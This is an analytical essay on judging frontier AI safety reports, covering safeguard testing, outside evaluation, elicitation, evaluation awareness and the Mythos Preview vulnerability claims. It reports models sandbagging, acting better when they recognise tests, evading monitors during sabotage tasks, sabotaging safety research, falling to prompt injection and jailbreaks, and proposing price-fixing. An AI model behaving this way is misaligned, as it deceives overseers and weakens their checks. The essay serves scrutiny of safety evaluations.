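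SOC 2 auditors work from criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, although each company chooses its own controls to meet them. There are no agreed criteria for safeguards against AI misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It consists entirely of defences that developers already run in production, so a company could not easily argue that it is impractical. Until the industry accepts a standard like this, auditors can check whether a developer does what it promised, but they have no shared basis for judging whether the promise was adequate.

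### Testing before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper by FAR.AI researchers (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025), argues that developers should report results from dangerous-capability tests run both before and after they apply safety measures.

When a finished model gives testers no useful help with chemical weapons, it may know too little to help, or it may know enough and refuse. Only a test without safeguards can distinguish these cases. If the model knows too little, its safeguards have not really been tested, and a more capable successor may need better ones. If it knows enough, preventing misuse depends on the refusals. Anyone who gets round them, or who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and removes the refusals, gains the full capability.

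Bowen and colleagues illustrated the point with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested the models' chemistry knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
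|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Knowledge scores alone would not distinguish GPT-4o from o1. Compliance scores alone would also make o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look alike, although o1 would be more dangerous than Gemini if its refusals failed. Bowen and colleagues present this approach as a proof of concept and describe their cut-offs, 60 percent for knowledge and 20 percent for compliance, as arbitrary. A model that usually refuses direct requests may also give in to a determined attacker.

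Developers have since published more results of both sorts, but some tests don't fit neatly into "before" or "after" safeguards. A developer may have a version of the model trained to be helpful without any safeguards, a finished model trained to refuse, and a product that adds filters and monitors to the finished model. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests on the finished model without its production safeguards, so the results reflect the refusal training but not the other safeguards. OpenAI explains this clearly, but someone who saw only the scores could easily assume they showed how well the whole product resists jailbreaks.

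Anthropic's labels also require careful reading. The summary of its September card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, but a later passage describes the same model as having "no safeguards" and mentions a separate "helpful-only" version. Labels can also be wrong, and two days after publishing its June card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

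The product may even contain a second model that takes over when a safeguard triggers. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) pointed to a footnote about Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, which has identical weights, because Fable's cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. More worryingly, paddo found that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests was against the fallback model. A test of Fable 5.1's own resistance to attack would have missed all of those breaks.

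### When the case for release rests on safeguards

Until the spring of 2025, leading developers generally justified a release by reporting that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. Within a few months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all accepted that their strongest models might give real help with biological weapons, and they began to justify releases by pointing to their safeguards instead.

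Their successors follow the same pattern. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology are what "allows us to make [Fable 5.2] available to all users".

A claim that a model lacks an ability is hard to prove, but if it is true, it will probably stay true for some time, until someone finds better tools or extra training. A safeguard has to keep working every day, and it can fail if an engineer misconfigures it or the company relaxes it after customers complain. Stealing the weights of a harmless model would give a thief nothing dangerous, but someone who stole the weights of Mythos 5.2 would have the model without the filters, which run on Anthropic's servers.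 The case for every release therefore depends partly on the developer's computer security.

The change also helps outsiders, because they can attack the safeguards of any model on public sale. In July 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

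No developer's own report could have supplied that comparison, but it was soon out of date. Constantin's article about the 85 percent cut in Fable 5's biology blocks appeared nine days after the results. Anthropic made the cut to reduce false positives, and it may not have helped attackers at all. FAR.AI's July test can't show whether it did, because it examined the earlier filters.

Developers still argue from inability where they can. On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and separately that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. Events outside any planned test can change such a combined judgement. In July, the system card for Claude Opus 5 relied on Anthropic's earlier assessment that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. By September, Anthropic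 had raised its rating of the risk from very low to low, citing uncertainty created by recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### How to read a statement in a safety report

A reader can work out what a statement is worth by asking six questions about it:

- Who ran the test?
- Which version of the model did they test, and with which safeguards switched on?
- How hard did they try to elicit the behaviour?
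- What threshold did they compare the result with?
- Who else could repeat the test?
- What would show the statement to be false?

The last question is often the most revealing, because sometimes no possible result would count against the statement.

The reader can then give the statement one of four marks. It is a vendor finding if only the developer has checked it. If an outside evaluator did the work but the developer published the result, it is an outside finding reported by the vendor. If the evaluator published the result itself, it is an outside finding published independently. The fourth mark, verified control, can apply only to a safeguard.

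*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) sets out a more elaborate method, which rates how well a document supports a claim from 0 to 4 in eight weighted categories. It gives the most weight to safeguards and the risk that remains after them, because many public safety claims fail there. It labels confidence in the evidence separately, since a well-organised document may rest on evidence that no outsider can inspect.

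The four marks concern only the evidence, so an outside review of a document doesn't improve its statements' marks. Simula's researchers reviewed Anthropic's June card to assess its transparency and verifiability, not to evaluate the models.

### Five statements from recent system cards

OpenAI's statement that Astra "meets our Critical threshold" is about what the model can do. OpenAI made this judgement under its own framework, with the qualification "with the right tools and access". Few outsiders could repeat the work, because OpenAI planned to give its most advanced cyber capabilities first to a group of testers. If Astra repeatedly failed against well-defended systems, even with good elicitation, that would count against the statement. The vendor's finding is still fairly believable, because its framework requires safeguards at this level even for use inside the company, and a false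 alarm would have meant applying them unnecessarily.

According to Anthropic's card for the 5.2 models, Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, the company's threshold for a model that can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence. In one exercise, participants had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help, either on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

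The elicitation was imperfect. Teams reported significant problems with the product and its tools, which may have lowered the scores. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in a newsletter, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but complains that nobody outside knows "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without that number, outsiders can't say which result would have shown the vendor's finding to be false.

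The third statement is that OpenAI has added misalignment monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in its external deployment of Astra. An inspector with access to OpenAI's systems could check this fairly quickly, but a customer can't, because a monitor that doesn't intervene leaves no trace in the model's answers. This is also a vendor finding, and confirming it wouldn't show how well the monitoring works. OpenAI's own evidence on that is mixed, since Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when OpenAI instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

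In September Anthropic stated that it had not found evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This is evidence that a safeguard works in use. Anthropic tested the model's robustness internally and with outside testers, and anyone with an account can make further attempts. But the statement covers only what Anthropic has found, so it would still be true if there were a jailbreak the company didn't know about. Anthropic also decides which jailbreaks count as critical. The overall judgement is a vendor finding, although any outside tester's result in the card would be an outside finding reported by the vendor.

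That mark applies to the whole of the fifth statement. Anthropic assessed the risk from automated AI research as low for Mythos 5.1, and wrote that METR's external testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Anthropic chose that wording, and "consistent with" can mean anything from firm agreement to a failure to find the opposite.

In November METR published a separate report on Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) mentions it as a third-party report that preceded the release. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. This gave the public an independent finding on a subject for which, in June, it had only the company's own account. Mowshowitz used the estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2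 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, which would have been hard to do with only the phrase "consistent with this assessment."

None of the five statements describes a verified control. FAR.AI's test of Fable 5 comes closer, but Fable 5 is an older model and the test did not track the safeguard over time.

### What each mark allows a reader to conclude

The practical value of a mark depends on who is reading it, because a company that buys access to a model, an insurer that covers the company's losses and a regulator have different decisions to make.

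| Mark | Buyer | Insurer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor finding | Prepare for any danger it reports, and ask for the evidence behind any reassurance | Ask further questions about a reported danger, and give no discount for a reassurance | Use it to decide what to examine first |
| Outside finding reported by the vendor | Ask to see the evaluator's full report | Give some credit once the full report is available | Obtain the full report and the terms of the work |
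| Outside finding published independently | Compare products, for the versions tested | Use it in pricing until the model or safeguard changes | Treat a bad result as grounds for a formal inquiry |
| Verified control | Rely on the safeguard within the stated scope and period | Make the safeguard a condition of cover | Accept it as evidence of compliance, and require a new check after major changes |

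A buyer can sometimes check part of a safeguard claim without outside help. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes the model's safeguards as "robust" and adds that many flagged queries go to less capable models. The buyer can check that routing on its own work, and has good reason to, because the routing affects the quality of the service it pays for. Checking whether the safeguards are robust is harder, but the buyer can ask for a contract that requires Anthropic to give notice before it changes the filters. The buyer would then at least know when an old test result no longer applied.

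### Whether the standard is too strict

A developer could object that this procedure makes every safety report look worthless. Four of the five statements above are vendor findings, and the fifth reached readers through the vendor. Because developers can't raise their own marks, a company that spends months on its tests gets the same mark as one that writes a single sentence. The more careful company might reasonably decide to publish less.

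The mark records only who has checked the statement. It doesn't grade honesty or effort, so the objection doesn't hold. Two vendor findings can still deserve very different degrees of belief. The six questions show much of that difference, so the company that spent months on its tests should do much better on them.

Vendor findings also help people decide where to look. OpenAI admits that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors, which gives an outside evaluator an obvious place to start. The breaks that paddo picked out of Anthropic's card suggest attacking the fallback model first.

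Capability findings can justify precautions too. A software maintainer who reads that Astra has reached the Critical level doesn't need a verified result before fixing known flaws and checking the backups. If OpenAI has exaggerated, the maintainer has lost some time on work that was probably worth doing anyway. Switching off an existing defence because a developer reports that its filters work would be much riskier, and the developer's report isn't enough to justify it.

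## What a report of no dangerous capability shows

A developer that reports no dangerous capability has usually run some tests, obtained scores and judged them too low to worry about. The step from those scores to "this model can't do it" depends on six premises:

1. The test is a good stand-in for the real danger.
2. The testers got the model to show its full ability.
3. The model did not recognise the test and hold back.
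4. The developer fixed the threshold before it saw the result.
5. The version it tested is the version it released.
6. The developer has explained how it got from the score to the judgement.

A model can be harmless even if the developer moved the threshold or explained nothing, but outsiders then have little way to tell. Even small doubts about the premises add up. If a reader gave each of the six a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all six held would be 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. A failed premise weakens the report as evidence that the model is safe, but it doesn't make the model dangerous.

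### From the test to the real danger

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone release a new pathogen, so developers test something related. In one of Anthropic's biology tests from June 2026, Mythos 5 had to predict which of 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble correctly. Anthropic describes this skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing viruses. A low score would therefore be more informative than a high one, but only if someone designing a pathogen needs the skill, and an attacker might find a route the testers never considered.

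Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined this step closely for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued in 2025 that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Its tests indicated that Gemini did not have both.

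Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering in which reviewers check each claim, the evidence for it and the inference between them. They also look for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine the conclusion if left unanswered. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then worked out how the model might cause severe harm, weighed the test results and wrote three arguments against the case. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

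The reviewers praised the case for its clear argument and thoughtful tests, and praised DeepMind for publishing the tests. They found moderate support for two narrow claims, that Gemini did not robustly show top-human stealth on DeepMind's tasks and that it did not reliably show the kinds of situational awareness the tests measured. But they found only weak support for the claim the safety case needs, which is that Gemini lacked these abilities in actual use. They declined to give numerical probabilities because they found them too subjective and the pieces of evidence too closely related.

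The reviewers were more critical of the reasoning about stealth. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers answered with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes.

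The CrowdStrike incident is enough to refute the assumption as DeepMind stated it, even though it is the only example that meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at losses of $1 billion. DeepMind could reply that its safety case covers misaligned models, not accidents, but a misaligned model with the same access could presumably do similar damage with a single change.

The reviewers could not establish exactly what DeepMind was claiming. The company had not defined severe harm in the safety case, or specified whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. It also had not explained whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release. They held the case to the standard for a release decision, which is too harsh if DeepMind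 meant it only as research.

### How hard the testers tried

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound. When a model fails a test, nobody has a principled way to tell whether better elicitation would have improved the result.

Three cases from 2025 and earlier show how much elicitation can matter. Stein-Perlman (2025) collected them in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. He wrote that he had cherry-picked the examples because the companies published too little for a systematic analysis.

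The largest jump in scores after improved elicitation was on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the memory set aside for it. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and the model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with several attempts. The software therefore accounted for most of the gain, and retries for the rest.

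GPT-4 Turbo is an OpenAI model, so the jump is evidence about Meta's testing method, not about the capabilities of Meta's own models. Stein-Perlman added that Meta's model wasn't dangerous. Meta's conclusion was correct, but its tests couldn't support it because they would have produced equally reassuring results for a dangerous model.

The second case is Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability. By Stein-Perlman's account, the company first gave the model one attempt per task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, and the result was about 0.72, although the model was the same. A simple calculation shows how retries can have such a large effect. If a model has a 15 percent chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries is

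1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73

The more relevant score depends on how people use the model. A researcher who can run eight versions of a program and keep the fastest gets results close to the higher score, while the lower score applies to someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

In the third case, Anthropic and METR both tested Claude Sonnet 3.6 on the same part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The model scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test, but had scored 0.51 in METR's earlier one. The next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test, so the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman complained that it hadn't explained the gap.

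Anthropic's more recent reports give readers more detail. In June 2026 it tested whether Mythos 5 could design RNA sequences, and compared its results with those of 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. It ran the test eight times and plotted each run, except any that scored below the median human. It compared the model's average with two benchmarks, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score. On the quality of its best design, Mythos 5 passed only the lower benchmark. But one of its eight runs beat the best human, so it would have passed the higher benchmark if Anthropic had counted the best run, as DeepMind's recalculation did. Readers can see this only because Anthropic reported single runs as well as the average.

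Anthropic also disclosed that faulty tool calls had very slightly affected biology scores it had published for Opus 4.8, and it gave revised figures. It had not known about the errors when it published the original scores.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can judge the risk of misuse without perfect elicitation, as long as they get more out of the model than attackers could. Developers have an advantage because they can test versions without safety training. That advantage may not be enough against a state's intelligence service, and it disappears if someone steals the weights. It also doesn't help much with a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had found.

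### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two ways this can distort results. A model may sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability, or it may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Models can now often recognise tests. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's internal activity could largely be used to tell tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour had been modest so far. In one test of Mythos 5, a prescription for ten times the normal dose of the blood thinner warfarin was about to go out automatically with no pharmacist on duty. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the "correct" behaviour would be.

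Anthropic measured Mythos 5's awareness of being tested by examining the model's internal activity with two techniques and by asking it afterwards how likely it was that the scenario had been a test. All three methods gave high rates of awareness, but their results agreed only weakly on which scenarios had made the model suspicious, so it is hard to correct a test score for awareness.

Anthropic also tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested by weakening a pattern of internal activity linked to behaving differently under observation. Across 200 scenarios, the model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. For example, it more readily accepted claims of authority that it couldn't verify. It was still very unwilling to help with biological or chemical weapons. The interference itself may have caused some of the extra misbehaviour, because weakening unrelated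 patterns sometimes had an effect of similar size. The experiment still suggests that ordinary tests make the model look somewhat better behaved than it is.

Sandbagging, where a model does badly on a test on purpose, is the bigger threat to a report of no dangerous capability. Anthropic sampled 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations and had Claude Mythos Preview look for signs of it. Staff reviewed nine suspicious cases. In two of them, a version of Mythos 5 without safety training wrote that it would not try too hard to get pathogen DNA past the screening that DNA suppliers use. In six, it considered refusing but went ahead, and in the last, the model declined to cheat on a speed test. Anthropic concluded that any effect on its results was probably small, partly because its most important biology tests used harmless tasks. The check can catch hesitation that a model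 writes down, but it is much less likely to catch a model that sandbags without mentioning it.

*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that METR planted fake labels in some tasks during an outside test of GPT-5. The model refused more often when the label indicated a test of dangerous cyber abilities, and it rarely mentioned the label in its final answer. Testers who mistook those refusals for failures would underestimate its abilities.

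Independent evaluators face the same problem, because the model can recognise their tests too. The UK's AI Security Institute showed pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one an imitation, to Mythos 5. The model picked the real one 84 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for Opus 4.7 and 50 percent for guessing. Yet it never mentioned that it might be being tested during the institute's main evaluation. The institute warned that it couldn't be confident the model's good behaviour would carry over to real use. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions that Apollo Research and METR have raised the same concern in their outside reviews.

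If a model holds back in both the developer's tests and an outsider's, both sets of results understate its capabilities, so their errors are not independent. Outsiders may even have the harder task, because the developer can build realistic tests from transcripts of real use and can examine the model's internal activity. The institute needed special access from Anthropic for its methods of making tests more realistic.

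Some evidence is reassuring. Models tend to suspect too often that they are being tested, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, an article on 2025 research by Needham and colleagues. A model that also mistook real situations for tests would behave in them much as it did for the testers. Anthropic similarly notes that extreme scenarios might seem suspicious to a model even if they really happened. It adds that earlier models behaved after release broadly as its tests had predicted. This is decent evidence about common behaviour but weaker evidence about rare, high-stakes situations, for which Anthropic has no reliable source of real transcripts.

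### When the developer set the threshold

If a developer can decide which scores count as dangerous after seeing the results, it can report no dangerous capability whatever the model scores. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles. Stein-Perlman pointed out that one of them, Deep Research, had solved 70 percent of these puzzles, and that OpenAI had never specified what would be sufficient.

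He also found that Anthropic seemed to have dropped a standard. When writing about Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said that scores on one biology test were so high that the test could no longer rule out danger. For the Claude 4 models, it reported that they were below the threshold on this test and did not mention the earlier statement.

The June 2026 card is better in this respect. Anthropic published numerical benchmarks for its automated biology tests. It found new measures that separated recent models more clearly, but still applied the benchmarks to the old ones to stay consistent with earlier cards. Keeping the old measures makes it harder to move a threshold to suit the result.

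But passing a benchmark has no automatic consequence. Mythos 5 passed at least one benchmark on both automated tests for CB-2, the threshold for help with new chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of CB-2. *Section 2*, a reader's notes on the Mythos Preview card, records that since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk. This is reasonable, because no single test should settle such a question, but it also means that fewer results could force the company to act.

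### Which version the developer tested

Developers test several versions of a model during training, and the final one may differ from all of them. Most of the human-run biology exercises for Mythos 5 used an earlier version without safety training. Anthropic had not directly compared this version with the final model, but expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities. This assumption is plausible, but a comparison could have tested it.

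Sometimes a developer relies on its assessment of another model, as Anthropic did when it judged Claude Opus 5 partly by comparison with Fable 5. Stein-Perlman had objected to a similar argument in 2025, when Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4. Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so being weaker than Opus 4 didn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. The argument is stronger for Opus 5, because Anthropic had not thought Fable 5 dangerous in the relevant way, but it still depends on that earlier judgement being right.

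### Whether the developer explains its judgement

Stein-Perlman mainly complained that companies reported strong scores and called their models safe without explaining why. OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three, but OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice biology tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten. Stein-Perlman accepted that DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety, although the company hadn't published its thresholds for those tests either.

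A reader of his critique defended the companies' high bar. The reader argued that a strong score exaggerates how useful a model would be in practice, because current tests don't require it to remember things over long periods or keep learning. Anthropic now openly makes a similar argument. It gives less weight to impressive results from short tests because AI abilities in real work tend to lag behind test scores.

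In the same card, Anthropic gives the evidence on both sides of its CB-2 judgement. In the exercise that pointed most strongly towards CB-2, six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Other evidence pointed away from CB-2. Experts rarely found the model's ideas new, and the model carried out plans despite having identified flaws in them. Anthropic also could not test in a laboratory whether any of the designs would work. It called the judgement "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models.

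This answers much of the 2025 complaint, because a biologist can now read the reasons and disagree with them. Anthropic still has not described what result would have changed its mind.

Other developers may not be doing the same. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, mentions a 2025 template by McCaslin and colleagues that helps outsiders check whether a report of a dangerous-capability evaluation has enough detail. But the survey also cites an index of developers' transparency on which the average score has fallen.

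### Headlines and tables in the June card

A report can contain all the evidence and still give the wrong impression in its opening. Simula's researchers made this criticism of Anthropic's June card, which they also compared with four earlier Anthropic cards. They found that the card overstated how much outsiders could verify and understated how much the model had worsened on some safety measures. They also noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about test answers in its training data.

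Anthropic's main test of behaviour is an example of the first problem, because nobody outside the company could repeat it. It used about 1,450 scenarios written for Claude models, some based on real sessions inside the company. Petri, a smaller public tool, has 173 scenarios that anyone can run. The UK institute and Meridian Labs, the non-profit that maintains Petri, ran it on Mythos 5 and found that the model tied with other recent Claude models for the best behaviour on nearly all measures. The results of this repeatable test matched Anthropic's favourable overall assessment.

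The researchers named three areas in which safety had declined. The best known is sabotage of safety research, where the UK institute's figures were 14 percent for Mythos 5, 2 percent for Mythos Preview and 1 percent for Opus 4.8. Simula summarised this as a roughly sevenfold increase. The figures cover only runs in which the institute had already written the first steps. Simula's summary omits this condition, which makes the finding sound worse than it was, because Mythos 5 never began sabotage unprompted. The institute still considered the increase noteworthy because a model might start behaving badly in real use and then continue.

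The criticism is strongest on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Anthropic called Fable 5 its "most robust generally-available model" against such attacks, but the company's own results, shown here for models using extended reasoning, are more mixed.

| Successful attacks | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
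| Outside benchmark, within 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding, per attempt, with safeguards | 0.41% | 0.0% | 2.09% |
| Web browsing, per attempt, with existing safeguards | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Web browsing, per attempt, with updated safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |

With the safeguards then in use, web-browsing attacks succeeded 13 times as often on Mythos 5 as on Opus 4.8, which was already generally available. Anthropic had developed safeguards that closed the gap but had not yet deployed them. The card's opening summary says how Mythos 5 compares on coding and computer use but omits web browsing.

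The researchers are less convincing on the third area, responses to people at risk of self-harm. Anthropic acknowledged that decline in the opening summary.

Anthropic's launch announcement was more favourable than the card. It described the model's misbehaviour in the company's automated assessment as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The card also includes a simulation by Andon Labs in which AI models ran competing vending machines. Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing, and it called the practice "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before going ahead.

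### The developers' replies

Developers work to release dates, and thorough review takes time. The review of DeepMind's safety case took four person-months of work spread over three months, about as long as Fable 5 was on sale before its successor came out. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the commercial pressure and leave open whether reviewers could work faster. But much of the work can be done before the model is finished. A developer can define severe harm, describe how it will use the model and publish its thresholds months before the final tests.

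A second defence is that publishing the details of a test can be harmful, because they might help an attacker and because questions that appear online can end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic kept its virus and RNA sequences unpublished so that it could be confident the model had not seen the answers. Barrett and colleagues accept that some evidence must stay confidential, but they ask developers to disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Secrecy is harder to justify for the threshold, the score at which a company would change its mind, because an attacker would learn very little from it. Stein-Perlman thought that publishing this reasoning should be easy, and that better elicitation and real accountability would be harder.

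Developers also build in a margin of safety by setting a warning threshold below the dangerous level, so that a model should trigger the warning even if the tests underestimate its capabilities. DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below the warning threshold, any model the company develops before the next scheduled round of tests will stay below the dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody knows how wide the margin is, and that the warning signs might appear at the same time as the danger. The jump from 5 to 100 percent on Meta's benchmark would have crossed almost any margin.

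The most convincing reply is to avoid relying on the negative result. Anthropic found it hard to determine whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, so it assumed the model had and applied the safeguards. It also gave Fable 5 new filters on advanced biology, even though it judged that model to fall short of CB-2. If that judgement was wrong, the filters would still protect against misuse by ordinary users, but Anthropic conceded that a determined state might well get the unfiltered model by stealing the weights.

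## When a developer announces a danger that outsiders cannot yet test

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Most outsiders could not test this claim. Over the next seven months, software maintainers fixed some of the flaws, and outsiders could check a good part of what Anthropic had announced.

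### Three versions of the claim

Anthropic published a launch announcement, a technical post and a system card on the same day, and the three differ in what they claim.

The launch announcement made the boldest claim. Anthropic wrote that it had used the model to find "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" (flaws that the software's own developers don't know about), many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. It referred readers to the technical post for evidence.

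*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim of "thousands" of flaws and explains how the model searched for them. The researchers gave copies of the model a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked them to find a vulnerability, and let them experiment. Each copy focused on a different file, and a final copy judged whether the reported flaws were real and interesting. The post describes several in detail, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines remotely and a 17-year-old one that gave strangers full control of some FreeBSD servers. Over 99 percent of the flaws had no fix yet, so the researchers withheld their details. They were also "unable to state with certainty" that the thousands of flaws were as severe as the model had rated them.

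The system card contains no count of flaws. Anthropic wrote in it that the model could find zero-days by itself and in many cases turn them into working attacks, but the card's tests mostly used known flaws. CyberGym, the source of the scores that Newport cited, requires a model to reproduce a known flaw from a rough description. Another test gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. The model tried to turn them into attacks on the browser's JavaScript engine, which ran without Firefox's other defences. It succeeded in 181 of 250 runs, but almost every success used the same two flaws.

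According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's safety framework did not require the company to withhold the model. The decision therefore didn't depend on a published threshold that readers could compare with the results.

### The 198 reports

The technical post describes one human check on the thousands of reported flaws. Anthropic hired security contractors to validate reports before it sent them to maintainers, and by launch day they had reviewed 198. The contractors' severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89 percent of those reports and came within one level in 98 percent. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining reports were equally accurate, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

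For a random sample, 198 reports would be plenty. The margin of error on the 89 percent would be

1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 198) ≈ 0.044

so the rate for all the reports would probably lie between 85 and 93 percent. But Anthropic did not choose the reports at random. It sent the contractors the most severe ones first, and these may have been easier or harder to rate than the others.

The review is decent evidence that the model's severity ratings were not arbitrary. It does not establish a false-positive rate, because agreeing on a flaw's severity is different from confirming that the flaw is real, and the post omits the number of reports the contractors rejected. The contractors also worked for Anthropic, and maintainers might have judged the same flaws differently.

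A larger review followed within seven weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, covers 1,752 possible flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Six outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, found that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real and 1,094 (62.4 percent) deserved a high or critical rating. Because a reviewer who agreed exactly with the model would also have chosen high or critical, exact agreement in this group was at most 62.4 percent, below the 89 percent from April.

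The evidence for "thousands" was stronger. The model had rated 6,202 open-source flaws high or critical, and 62.4 percent of those is nearly 3,900. That figure is still an extrapolation, but from a much larger review.

Maintainers were harsher than the firms. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

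### The critics' case

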